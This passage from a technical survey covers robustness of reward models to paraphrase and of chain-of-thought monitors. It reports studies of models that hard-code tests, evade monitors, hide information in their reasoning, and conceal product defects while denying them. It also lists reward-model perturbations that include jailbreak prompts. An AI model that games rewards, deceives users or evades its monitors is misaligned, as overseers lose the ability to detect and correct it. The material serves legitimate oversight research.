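Such training can only teach the reconstructor to use details that the activation contains. Denamganaï's linear probe, which predicts a sentence embedding of the transcript from the activation, recovered few of the details that separate true accounts from rivals. The embedding can express most of these details, since replacing the prediction with the exact embedding closed 80.8% of the gap to a perfect score on the original accounts and 59.7% on the paraphrased ones. A more powerful probe might recover more from the activation.

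Changing the objective may not be enough either. Denamganaï also tested an *Activation Oracle*, a model trained to answer questions about activations without any reconstruction loss. The oracle's descriptions of Gemma's activations closed 19% of the distance on the original accounts when DeepSeek read them, compared with 26% for Gemma's NLA. The oracle was at some disadvantage because its only prompt was "Describe this text" and it read a layer it hadn't been trained on.

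## Reward models penalised for changing their score on paraphrases

Researchers have trained reward models with paraphrase penalties and with contrastive pairs, neither of which has been tried on reconstructors. Reward models are also easier to test than reconstructors, because people have already marked which of two answers is better.

### What the preference loss rewards

The preference loss introduced earlier is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$ is the chosen answer's lead. It falls whenever the lead grows, whatever the reason. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features $\phi_i$, such as whether the facts are right, how long the answer is and whether it has bullet points. A step of gradient descent then changes the weight of feature $i$ in proportion to

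$$(1-\sigma(m))\,\big(\phi_i(x,y_w) - \phi_i(x,y_l)\big).$$

The weight on length therefore rises whenever the chosen answer is longer, even if people chose it for its accuracy. It keeps rising even after the model ranks the pair correctly, because the first factor is still 0.12 when the chosen answer's score is ahead by 2.

Surface cues alone can lower a reward model's loss. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fitted simple predictors to features such as length, punctuation and the number of hedging words. These predictors picked the answer people preferred in 67.4% of pairs from MT-Bench, a set of human votes on chatbot answers. A reward model that used only those cues and always scored the predicted answer 0.73 higher than the other would have an average loss of 0.63, compared with 0.69 for one that scored all answers the same.

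Length is hard to control for. RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, was designed to keep the better answers from being longer, but it overcorrects, so always choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time.

### Altered inputs and leading reward models

Wu and colleagues altered RewardBench's prompts and answers in 28 ways and tested ten of the models that ranked highest on it in December 2024. The table gives accuracy before and after the changes for two of them; guessing would give 50%. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scores each answer separately, while Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B reads both answers and names the better one.

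| Change | Reward-8B | Critic-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase by a language model | 91 → 75 | 92 → 82 |
| Translate into Spanish and back, five times | 90 → 75 | 92 → 79 |
| Convert to speech and back | 91 → 77 | 92 → 82 |
| Replace letters with look-alikes | 90 → 59 | 92 → 59 |
| Add typos (five kinds) | 91 → 84–88 | 92 → 88–90 |
| Append phrases such as "and true is true" | 92 → 85 | 93 → 92 |
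| Quote the better answer in the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it (two kinds) | 91 → 82–83 | 95 → 81–84 |
| Shift each letter of the prompt by 13 places | 91 → 66 | 95 → 86 |
| Shift each letter by 2 places | 91 → 60 | 95 → 80 |
| Swap the answer formats in maths problems | 95 → 73 | 97 → 83 |
| Append the other answer's code, where it never runs | 93 → 15 | 99 → 49 |
| Label better code "bad" and worse code "good" | 93 → 22 | 99 → 42 |
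| Add a jailbreak prompt (four kinds) | 91 → 87–95 | 92 → 89–98 |

The other seven changes, such as adding quotation marks or deleting one word, cost either model about two points at most.

Only the first three rows test rewording, and some of those drops may come from faulty paraphrases. The letter-shift rows mostly test whether a model can decode a cipher. The two-place version is also unfair because the instructions describe it as a shift of 13. The maths row shows the clearest case of a learned shortcut. In the original data, every right answer ends in a LaTeX box and every wrong answer ends under an "Answer" heading, so a model can score well without checking the arithmetic.

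### What the penalty recovers

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model on HelpSteer2, a set of scored answers to open-ended requests. They used the squared penalty introduced earlier for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently. Each cell in the table gives the result for the same model trained without the penalty, then the result with it.

| RewardBench category | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, altered | Drop, all changes | Drop, paraphrase only |
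|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 90.5 | 78.3 → 82.6 | 15.3 → 7.9 | 5.0 → 1.4 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 66.4 | 54.1 → 57.7 | 16.6 → 8.7 | 6.6 → 6.4 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 78.9 | 75.3 → 73.1 | 9.2 → 5.8 | 11.8 → 3.9 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 84.9 | 65.9 → 69.1 | 20.7 → 15.8 | 4.9 → 5.5 |

The penalty removed about half of the drop on the two chat categories, 37% of it on Safety, and 24% of it on Reasoning. It also reduced the drop under changes the model never trained on. On Chat, the drop under all changes except paraphrase fell from 15.9 to 8.3 points. A heavier penalty gave more protection against quoted answers in the prompt.

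But the drop in accuracy on altered inputs can also shrink because accuracy on unaltered inputs is lower. On Chat Hard, where the differences between answers are subtle, the penalised model's accuracy rose by 3.6 points on altered inputs and fell by 4.2 on unaltered ones, so more than half of the apparent gain in robustness came from lower accuracy on unaltered inputs. The drop under paraphrase, the only change the model had trained on, hardly moved on Chat Hard. On Safety, the penalised model was worse on both kinds of input.

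The penalised model was still more useful for choosing answers. Each reward model picked the best of 64 sampled answers, and the picks were either judged directly or used to fine-tune another model. A judge model preferred the penalised model's results in up to 59% of cases. Among answers of nearly equal length, the penalised model won 58% and 57% of the best-of-64 comparisons and 52% after fine-tuning. These length-matched sets contained only 100 to 250 answers, so the 52% could easily be chance. The judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, had also written the training paraphrases, so it and the penalised model may share some preferences.

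Wu and colleagues don't measure whether the penalty made the model less sensitive to small errors, and they describe research on sensitivity as complementary to theirs. The lower score on Chat Hard is consistent with a loss of sensitivity, but the ordinary model may have got some of its accuracy there from shortcuts that the penalty removed. Most of the drop also occurred without the penalty, since training on the same paraphrases as extra examples lowered the Chat Hard score to 67.5. Testing for a loss of sensitivity would require inserting small errors into correct answers and comparing how far each model's score falls.

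### A penalty that shrinks both gaps

Suppose the right answer to a question about a medicine is "one tablet every eight hours". A paraphrase says "a tablet at eight-hour intervals", and a subtly wrong answer says "one tablet every six hours". The reward model's score is $k$ times an internal feature that mixes meaning with familiar phrasing. The feature is 1 for the right answer, 0.6 for the paraphrase and 0.5 for the wrong answer. If the labels ask for a lead of 1 over the wrong answer, training minimises

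$$(0.5k - 1)^2 + \alpha\,(0.4k)^2,$$

which gives $k = 0.5/(0.25 + 0.16\alpha)$.

| Penalty weight $\alpha$ | Gap between right answer and paraphrase | Gap between right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

If everything else in the score shrank in proportion, no ranking would change. But suppose the model also adds 0.3 for a longer answer. The penalty doesn't shrink this bonus, because paraphrases are usually about as long as the originals. If the wrong answer is longer, the right answer scores 0.70 higher than the wrong one without the penalty, but 0.16 lower with $\alpha = 10$.

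Suppose the model also has a second, weaker feature that tracks the interval between tablets, with a value of 0.2 for both correct wordings and 0 for the wrong answer. A weight of 5 on this feature and 0 on the first satisfies both terms perfectly, so the penalty does not reduce the final gap, but it does slow learning. Starting from zero weights, gradient descent with $\alpha = 10$ takes about eight times as long to reach 90% of the desired gap as it does without the penalty. Stopping training early could therefore leave the model less sensitive to errors than it should be. More pairs that differ only in the interval would speed up learning.

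### Pairs that should differ and pairs that should tie

Crome, the method introduced in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), adds *causal pairs* to a reward model's training data. Each pair contains two versions of an answer that differ in one quality that matters for the question, such as accuracy or relevance. To make them, Gemini 2.0 Flash lists these qualities for each question in a set of ordinary preference pairs, then makes a good answer worse in one of them or a weak answer better. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

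Crome makes *neutral pairs* by attaching two answers to an unrelated question. Under "What is the capital of Peru?", the answers about eight and six hours are equally useless and should get the same score. They may still differ in length or formatting, so a model that rewards length regardless of the question will wrongly prefer the longer one. This method needs no paraphrases, so it can't introduce faulty ones. However, a model might learn to give every off-topic answer the same low score and still favour long answers that are on topic.

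Crome keeps only the synthetic pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about. With $\Delta$ for the difference between two scores, it minimises

$$-\sum_{\text{preferences}} \log\sigma(\Delta) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}} \big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

with $\lambda = 1$. (The paper prints the tie term with the opposite sign, which would push tied answers apart.) Each tie contributes $\log(2\cosh(\Delta/2))$, or roughly $\log 2 + \Delta^2/8$ when the difference is small. Near zero it works like the squared penalty, but it grows only linearly for large differences, so a single faulty tie has less influence.

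The table gives RewardBench accuracy for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that also adds comparisons between answers to different questions.

| Training | Average | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.1 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| RRM | 83.5 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 |
| Crome | 85.5 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 |

Crome beat ordinary training on Chat Hard by 7 to 17 points in all six cases tested (three base models, each trained in two ways), although RRM scored higher than Crome in three of them. The paraphrase penalty had lowered accuracy on the same category. Crome's results show that a model can train on ties without losing accuracy on subtle differences, but this isn't a controlled comparison of Crome and the paraphrase penalty, because the base models and data differ.

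Robustness also improved in a version of Crome where Gemma-3-27B wrote the synthetic pairs. Accuracy rose from 80.6 to 85.2 on RewardBench and from 60.0 to 67.9 on a reconstruction of reWordBench, so the drop between the two benchmarks shrank from 20.6 to 17.3 points despite the higher starting accuracy. With GPT-4 as judge, Crome's picks from 32 samples beat an ordinary reward model's picks in 45% of comparisons, lost in 22% and tied in the rest.

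Srivastava and colleagues also varied the neutral pairs, and every type they tried gave better results than causal pairs alone. Unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best results came from rewriting the rejected answer to match the chosen one's content while keeping its own style. Srivastava and colleagues warn that paraphrases can accidentally change the qualities that matter. Because every variant included the causal pairs, the ablations show that ties help when a model is also trained to detect errors, but not what harm ties would do on their own.

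Some of the gain probably comes from Gemini's ability to tell what counts as an error. In the pairwise version of the Gemma-2-9B model, Crome led RRM by 5.3 points with pairs from Gemini and by 2.6 points with pairs from Gemma-3-27B.

### Subtle errors in a better style

An earlier benchmark, *RM-Bench* (2024), had already tested how attractive style affects reward models' ability to detect small errors. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), each prompt comes with three correct and three incorrect answers. Each set of three has one concise answer, one detailed answer in plain text and one detailed answer with formatting. Every correct answer is compared with every incorrect one, which gives nine results. In *Easy* comparisons the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in *Normal* ones the styles match, and in *Hard* ones the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style.

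A reward model that judged only style would get all the Easy comparisons right, half the Normal ones and none of the Hard ones, while one that judged only correctness would do equally well on all three. Accuracy on the Normal comparisons therefore measures sensitivity to the error, and the difference in accuracy between Easy and Hard measures how much style interferes. In 2024, even the best of nearly 40 reward models struggled to beat chance when style favoured the wrong answer.

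Results from Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, show the same weakness in newer models:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 78.0 | 69.2 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4 | 78.0 | 54.4 |

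The Qwen3 models are small and learned from a single preference dataset, so stronger reward models may do much better.

DynaCF reweights training pairs instead of adding an invariance penalty. It uses simple rules to edit the formatting, wordiness or tone of the chosen answer, then measures how much that answer's score lead over the rejected one changes. Pairs whose lead changes a lot get less weight in the loss, down to a tenth. For both models, Normal accuracy rose along with Hard accuracy, so the models became less dependent on style without becoming less sensitive to errors. The weights have to be updated as the model learns. When Liu and colleagues computed them only once, before training, Qwen3-4B's Hard accuracy fell to 38.5%, lower than with ordinary training.

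### Measuring both properties at once

Developers also use general-purpose language models as judges, and some 2026 studies test whether these judges respond to the right changes. The tests in *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), for example, include rewrites that should reverse a verdict, and paraphrases and format changes that shouldn't.

In the most careful measurement, Chen and colleagues made small edits to scientific claims. Some edits made a claim broader or more confident than the evidence allowed, while others changed only its format, register or word order. Three people decided which edits changed the claim. Seven judge models then graded the sentences, and Chen and colleagues set each model's threshold so that the model ignored at least 90% of the harmless edits.

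On average, the judges kept their verdict for 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it for only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. The best judge detected 56.1% of the edits that mattered, and the worst detected 9.3%. Judges detected a stronger quantifier 44.5% of the time, but a deleted hedge only 21.0% of the time. A looser threshold would catch more of these edits but also produce more false alarms. Judges that pass every paraphrase test may still miss most small overstatements.

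*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures a broader kind of invariance, where equally good answers should score equally even if their content differs. When the prompt asks for a winner at Wimbledon 2019, one reward model gives Novak Djokovic –1.3 and Robert Farah –19.3, although both won titles. Jack Sock, who didn't win one, gets –18.8, slightly higher than Farah.

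Their remedy, which needs no retraining, runs the reward model several times with dropout to estimate how noisy each score is, then gives the same reward to answers whose scores are probably close. This removes small real differences along with accidental ones. For a reward model called GRM, the share of equally good pairs that scored as ties rose from 41.4% to 78.5%, but the share of unequal pairs in which the better answer clearly won fell from 97.0% to 82.6%. For Skywork V1, ties rose from 42.4% to 52.5%, with a loss of only 1.8 points on unequal pairs. The trade-off may be acceptable in practice, since across 24 comparisons of models trained with raw or grouped rewards, grouping was clearly better in ten and never clearly worse.

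In robotics, reward models score a video of a robot against a written goal. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, trained one with a penalty on the variance of its scores across paraphrases of the goal. Under the heaviest rewording, it gave 5.7% of videos both a failing and a passing score, compared with 20.0% for a general model that had no reward training. Its average error on a five-point scale was 0.37, compared with 1.02 for the general model. Another model of similar size, trained on robot data by other researchers, reached 8.6% and 0.46 without this penalty, so ordinary training may explain most of the improvement.

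The study also doesn't change the goal, for example from a pink bowl to a blue one. If the video alone makes the goal obvious, a model could ignore the text, pass every paraphrase test and still have a low error. But the study's paraphrases are unusually well checked. Two people reviewed a sample of 210 candidates, and at least one of them thought the meaning had changed in 25 cases. The automatic filter caught 24 of those.

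The clearest sign that a penalty can be too strong comes from language models that write answers rather than score them. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) trains models to respond alike to pairs of prompts that differ only in something irrelevant. When training used only such pairs, a heavier penalty made the responses more alike, but the heaviest also reduced accuracy on questions where the answers should differ. Adding pairs that call for different answers prevented this loss, and penalised models were then more accurate on those questions than models trained without the penalty, at every strength tested.

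Some reward models are already robust to rewording. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can judge which answers suit a particular user, the models' preferences persisted when another model paraphrased every answer. The benchmark's wrong answers violate the user's stated requirements, and such violations may be easier to detect than a single altered fact.

### When wording is part of quality

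One objection to this penalty is that wording often matters. A clear explanation is better than a muddled one with the same facts, and a gentle message may be better than a blunt one. If a reward model can't respond to such differences, it won't reward the model it trains for writing well.

Whether an edit is harmless depends on what the score is meant to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that a change of register shouldn't affect a judgement about evidence but should affect a judgement about tone. A developer who wants the score to cover tone therefore needs paraphrases that preserve tone. Wu and colleagues told their paraphraser to keep the style of each answer, so their penalty is less likely than it first appears to discourage legitimate sensitivity to tone. Crome can treat clarity as one of the qualities that matter, but only if the model that lists those qualities includes it.

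Another solution would be to keep the scores separate. HelpSteer2 rates each answer on five scales, which Wu and colleagues combine into one number. Penalising the model only for changing its correctness score on paraphrases would let its other scores vary with style, but Wu and colleagues didn't test this.

Hedging shows why a fixed list of stylistic features won't work. Viswanathan and colleagues treat it as a distraction. They trained a reward model on data in which a fifth of the pairs favoured hedged answers over equally correct confident ones, and a model trained on its scores began to write "possibly" in almost every sentence. Chen and colleagues treat a hedge as part of the claim, because deleting "may" can turn a supported statement into an unsupported one. These views are compatible if a reward model credits a hedge only when the evidence warrants it. For example, "The drug may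 help" is a good summary of one small trial but not of twenty large ones.

Adding filler to a sentence can change what it claims. Chen and colleagues had planned to use padded sentences as harmless edits, but their generator added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. Most annotators thought that 31 of the first 46 padded sentences claimed more than the evidence allowed. After a filter removed such phrases, the number fell to 5 of 46, but the annotators still disagreed too often about padding for the researchers to count it as harmless.

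## Chain-of-thought monitors and reworded reasoning

A model writes out its reasoning and continues from it to an answer, and a monitor uses the same text to judge what the model is doing. The monitor's task depends on how the model uses the text, and researchers tested that first.

### Two tests on one model

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran a mistake test and a paraphrase test on the same 175-billion-parameter model. The model answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions, writing about four sentences of reasoning for each question.

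In the mistake test, a second model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to include an error. The original model continued from there and answered. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. When the second model changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the original model calculated 6% instead of 7.2% and chose a wrong option, 4.67%.

In the paraphrase test, Lanham and colleagues had another model reword only the beginning of the reasoning, because the end usually states the answer. This model did not see the question. The original model again continued the reasoning and answered the question.

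| Questions | Answers changed by a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 23% | 71% | 66% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 21% | 68% | 71% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 20% | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 15% | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 11% | 88% | 90% |
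| ARC Easy (school science) | 7% | 96% | 96% |

The percentages for mistakes are averages over the positions where the mistake could fall. Rewording left accuracy nearly unchanged on almost all the tasks.

Neither test means much alone, but together they separate four cases:

| | A mistake changes the answer | A mistake doesn't change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Rewording doesn't change the answer** | The model uses what the reasoning means | The model ignores the reasoning, or corrects the mistake |
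| **Rewording changes the answer** | The model uses both meaning and wording, or its answers are unstable | The model relies on something in the wording |

On algebra, the model often seems to have used the meaning of the reasoning. On the easy science questions, it mostly didn't need the reasoning, so the text would have given a monitor little information about how the model reached its answers.

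The paraphrase result is weaker evidence than it looks. Accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, if as many go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Also, rewording can only remove a benefit where reasoning provided one, and reasoning raised accuracy by 15 points on algebra but by less than 5 on every other task. The case against information hidden in the wording therefore rests mostly on algebra.

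The edits were also imperfect. At least 80% of the inserted mistakes were plausible. One sample paraphrase drops the word "only" from a statement that the only similarity between light and sound is that both are waves. The mistake test also has the model regenerate the rest of its reasoning, which can change the answer even without a mistake, so the figures in the table probably overstate the effect of the mistakes.

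*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) found that mistakes in the reasoning changed answers most often when the model split a question into subquestions and answered them separately, and least often with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

### Reasoning models

These findings may not carry over to newer reasoning models, which developers train specifically to work through problems in text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that when a chat model reasons because a prompt tells it to, its reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as its answers.

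Reasoning models' answers don't always depend on identifiable steps. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, cut reasoning off at successive points and sampled ways of continuing it. They looked for passages that clearly changed the probability of the final answer by more than 0.10. On graduate-level science questions, 42% of the reasoning samples from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B contained at least one such passage. The figure was 15% for the smaller GPT-OSS-20B on ethical judgements. Most of these samples therefore had no single decisive step for a mistake test to alter, though many small effects could still add up.

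Reasoning can also affect an answer but omit what a monitor needs. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) examines reasoning that another test had labelled unfaithful because it didn't mention a hint in the prompt. The paper's own test replaces all of the reasoning with three dots and counts the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. Reasoning can pass this test without mentioning the hint, but a monitor looking for the hint's influence would still find no mention of it.

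### How much reasoning can add for a monitor

A monitor can often guess something about a model's behavior from the prompt alone, for example that the model is more likely to cheat on a very hard task. In an earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues work out how much more a monitor can learn from the reasoning.

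Let $X$ be the prompt, $Z$ the reasoning, $O$ the model's output, and $Y$ the property to detect, such as whether a program merely hard-codes the answers to its tests. They assume that $Y$ depends only on the prompt and the output. The *conditional mutual information* $I(Y;Z\mid X)$ is the average amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about $Y$ for someone who already knows the prompt. If $\delta$ is the difference in accuracy between the best possible monitor that reads both and the best possible monitor that reads only the prompt, then

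$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z\mid X)}.$$

With 0.005 nats of information, for example, reasoning can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. With none, it can't help at all.

Reasoning may also determine a lot about the output but nothing about the property of interest. What it reveals about the property equals what it reveals about the output, minus whatever has no bearing on the property:

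$$I(Y;Z\mid X) = I(O;Z\mid X) - I(O;Z\mid X,Y).$$

If a model's reasoning determines whether its program uses a loop or recursion, but not whether the program hard-codes the tests, the two terms on the right are equal and the monitor gains nothing. A model can therefore need its reasoning to do a task without that reasoning helping a monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) makes the same point in its title. It also distinguishes questions about *influence*, such as why a model gave an answer. Two identical answers can have different causes, so the assumption that $Y$ depends only on the prompt and the output doesn't hold for these questions.

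Real monitors do worse than the best possible one. We can think of a monitor as predicting the output from the reasoning, with probabilities $q$, and then judging that output, with probabilities $v$. If $\pi$ gives the model's true output probabilities and $g$ the correct judgement, the monitor's total error $\epsilon$ satisfies

$$\epsilon \le \mathbb E\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(O\mid X,Z)\,\|\,q(O\mid X,Z)\big) + \mathbb E\,\mathrm{KL}\big(g(Y\mid X,O)\,\|\,v(Y\mid X,O)\big),$$

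where KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The monitor's accuracy is then within $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ of the best possible. The term with $q$ is the *information gap*, a slightly misleading name, because it measures how badly the monitor misreads information that is present. The term with $v$ is the *elicitation error*, which comes from misjudging the output. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to cause most failures with current models.

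### Which edits should change a verdict?

Paraphrase invariance and content sensitivity both concern the information gap. A monitor is too sensitive to wording if rewording the reasoning changes $q$ but not $\pi$. It is insensitive to content if an edit to the reasoning changes $\pi$ but not $q$.

It therefore makes sense to require paraphrase invariance from a monitor only where the monitored model passes something like the paraphrase test. If a change of wording alone would make the model write a different program, the best possible monitor would change its prediction too, and an invariant monitor would be wrong. A monitor that used the model's own output probabilities would have no information gap. According to Anwar and colleagues, this explains why Stickland and Korbak found that a model trained to conceal information in its reasoning was its own best monitor.

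This also affects how to test a monitor with a one-step edit. Suppose an experimenter changes "I'll write a general sorting function" in the reasoning to "I'll return the two expected lists". The program the model already wrote is still general, so an alarm would be wrong about that program, but it may be right about what the edited reasoning would lead to. The experimenter therefore has to let the model continue from the edited text and then label the new program. If that program is also general, a monitor that raises no alarm hasn't missed anything.

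Misses and false alarms need separate figures. For example, a monitor might catch 80% of hacks and wrongly flag 5% of honest programs before rewording, but catch only 60% and wrongly flag 2% afterward. If 5% of programs are hacks, its accuracy rises from 94.3% to 96.1%, although it misses twice as many hacks. *Monitoring Monitorability* uses a better summary than accuracy. It multiplies the share of bad cases caught by the share of good cases not flagged, and this product falls from 0.76 to 0.59 in the example.

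Many monitor evaluations change the prompt rather than the reasoning. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes several in which the model receives an answer hint or an incentive to answer wrongly, and the monitor must detect that influence from the reasoning. These tests can be noisy, so Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a filter for cases where noise dominates in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. The tests measure the whole path from influence to verdict, and because the reasoning changes along with the prompt, it's unclear from a failure whether the monitor misread a decisive step.

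Evidence from other tasks is mixed. In Denamganaï's lineups, a language model that read the transcript almost always ranked the true account above rivals with one or two false claims. But the judges that Chen and colleagues tested on scientific claims caught only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. The model could compare accounts side by side, while the judges graded single sentences. A monitor usually sees one piece of reasoning with nothing to compare it to, so the judges' result may better predict how well it will perform.

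### Training the model that writes

If the information is missing, a better monitor won't help, but training can change what the model writes. In their earlier paper, Anwar and colleagues reward a model for reasoning that makes its output predictable. For each prompt, the model produces 16 pieces of reasoning, each followed by an output. The reward for output $o_i$ and its reasoning $z_i$ starts from

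$$\hat I_i = \log \pi(o_i\mid x,z_i) - \log\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16}\pi(o_i\mid x,z_k).$$

The reward is $\log 16$, or 2.77 nats, if the output is impossible after each of the other 15 pieces of reasoning, and zero if it is equally likely after all 16. Training then divides this value by the output's length and caps the result. The method is a form of contrastive training that needs no labels or monitor. The negatives all answer the same prompt, so reasoning that only restates the topic gets no reward.

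Each task used in the evaluation had a loophole in its training reward. In one, the model saw two of the three tests that its program had to pass and could hard-code their answers. In another, the checker accepted any negative number as the solution to a maths problem. A third task rewarded any formal statement that compiled, even if it didn't express the intended theorem.

In the maths and theorem tasks, the monitor became much less accurate during ordinary training, although the model was not rewarded for evading it. Adding a reward for avoiding the monitor's suspicion lowered its accuracy further in all three tasks. When the information reward was also added, accuracy stayed high on programming and maths but held up less well on theorems.

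A judge model also rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 on *legibility* (how easily a person can follow it) and *coverage* (how much it includes of what is needed to reach the output). After ordinary training on the programming task, legibility was 4.0 but coverage was only 0.8. Training with both the information reward and the monitor reward brought coverage to 2.6. Coverage can be a misleading measure, though, because on maths the monitor reward alone raised it from 2.1 to 3.3 while making the monitor less accurate. This happened because the model wrote genuine-looking reasoning before outputs that exploited the loophole.

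Monitorability also depends on the rewards and data used in training. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) attributes a loss of monitorability to badly specified rewards. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that ordinary reinforcement learning can improve monitorability, but only with some training data. It links these gains to closer attention to the prompt, not to greater reliance on the reasoning.

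Like an NLA's reconstruction score, the information reward can be as high for a private code as for plain English. *Monitorability Is Trainable* addresses this by requiring the trained model's outputs to stay close to those of the model before training, given the same reasoning. This constraint penalizes giving old words new meanings, but it can't remove a code that the starting model already has and would tend to preserve it.

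The new method also focuses on the least informative reasoning by giving no extra reward to the most informative quarter of samples. It uses no task reward, so developers can apply it as a separate stage after other training.

### Fewer misses, with and without false alarms

Anwar and colleagues started from a model they had trained to hard-code tests while evading a monitor. The table compares their full method with versions missing one part, and with a control that only rewards longer reasoning.

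| Training | Programs that are hacks | Correct programs | Hacks missed | False alarms on other programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 86.3% | 11.2% | 98.6% | 2.9% |
| Longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 96.1% | 3.0% |
| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 62.6% | 3.9% |
| Without the focus on the least informative | 25.6% | 34.0% | 52.3% | 13.8% |
| Without the constraint | 10.7% | 20.7% | 45.5% | 20.1% |

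The full method made hacks rarer and easier to detect and added few false alarms, but the monitor still missed most hacks. Longer reasoning explains little of the improvement, since the control's reasoning was about as long. The improvement came mainly from the model writing different reasoning. Given this reasoning, the starting model would also have written correct code.

*Monitoring Monitorability* multiplies the two success rates. By that measure, the version without the constraint would score higher than the full method, 0.44 to 0.36. But hacks are rare in that version, so only about a quarter of its alarms would be correct, compared with nearly four fifths for the full method. The version without the constraint also wrote far fewer correct programs.

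Another experiment used a customer-support model that had learned from synthetic documents to conceal product defects and hide its intention to do so. In conversations that involved a defect, training reduced the model's rate of denial from 55.6% to 24.5%. The monitor missed 60.5% of the denials before training and 6.9% after. After training, it was wrong in only 1.6% of all conversations, so false alarms must have been rare.

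Training helped less when reasoning was hard to monitor because it was short. Teaching GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter reasoning lowered its monitorability score on graduate-level science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The method recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition maths, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

On three benchmarks of harmful requests, a monitor read part of the reasoning and predicted whether the answer would be safe. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe answers, rose by 5 to 11 percentage points. In its reasoning, the model now less often planned to comply with a harmful request without carrying out the plan. Such plans can cause false alarms even when the monitor reads the text correctly.

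A model could also earn the information reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. In the earlier paper, when the prompt included a statement that an evaluator rewarded predictable answers, the share of chains of thought with at least two copies of the answer rose from 4% to 55%. But in the later experiments, monitorability hardly changed when Anwar and colleagues deleted copied answers from the reasoning.

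### Rewording the reasoning before use

A developer can have another model reword the reasoning at either of two points, and the choice determines what rewording can remove.

If the rewording happens after the model has finished, it changes only what the monitor reads. It may help a monitor that reacts badly to unusual phrasing, but it can't add information about an output that already exists. Writing $P(Z)$ for the reworded text,

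$$I(Y;P(Z)\mid X) \le I(Y;Z\mid X).$$

Monitors run outside the developer often receive reworded reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, OpenAI gave customers summaries instead of raw reasoning, and Anthropic offered summaries as one of its display modes. A monitor can't recover the decisive step from a summary that leaves it out.

If a paraphraser rewords the reasoning before the model answers, and the model can use only the new text, the rewording also changes the model's behaviour, because anything that depended on the exact phrasing can no longer affect the answer. If the paraphraser preserved only meaning, the reasoning could affect the answer only through its meaning, which is what a monitor is supposed to read.

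In the 2023 experiment, rewording barely reduced accuracy, but the reasoning was only four sentences long. GPT-OSS-120B wrote about 71 sentences on graduate-level science questions. If a paraphraser had an independent 0.5% chance of introducing an error into each sentence, 2% of four-sentence texts would contain an error, compared with 30% of 71-sentence texts. The model might detect some of these errors, and others might not matter. But the harm would be greatest on tasks like the algebra questions, where answers depend heavily on the reasoning and monitoring it is most informative. Rewording the reasoning as the model works also adds delay and requires more computation.

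Rewording a chain of thought does not remove information carried by its claims, just as a paraphraser between a verbalizer and a reconstructor does not. It also cannot supply a reason that the model never wrote down.

### Reasoning that stays unwritten

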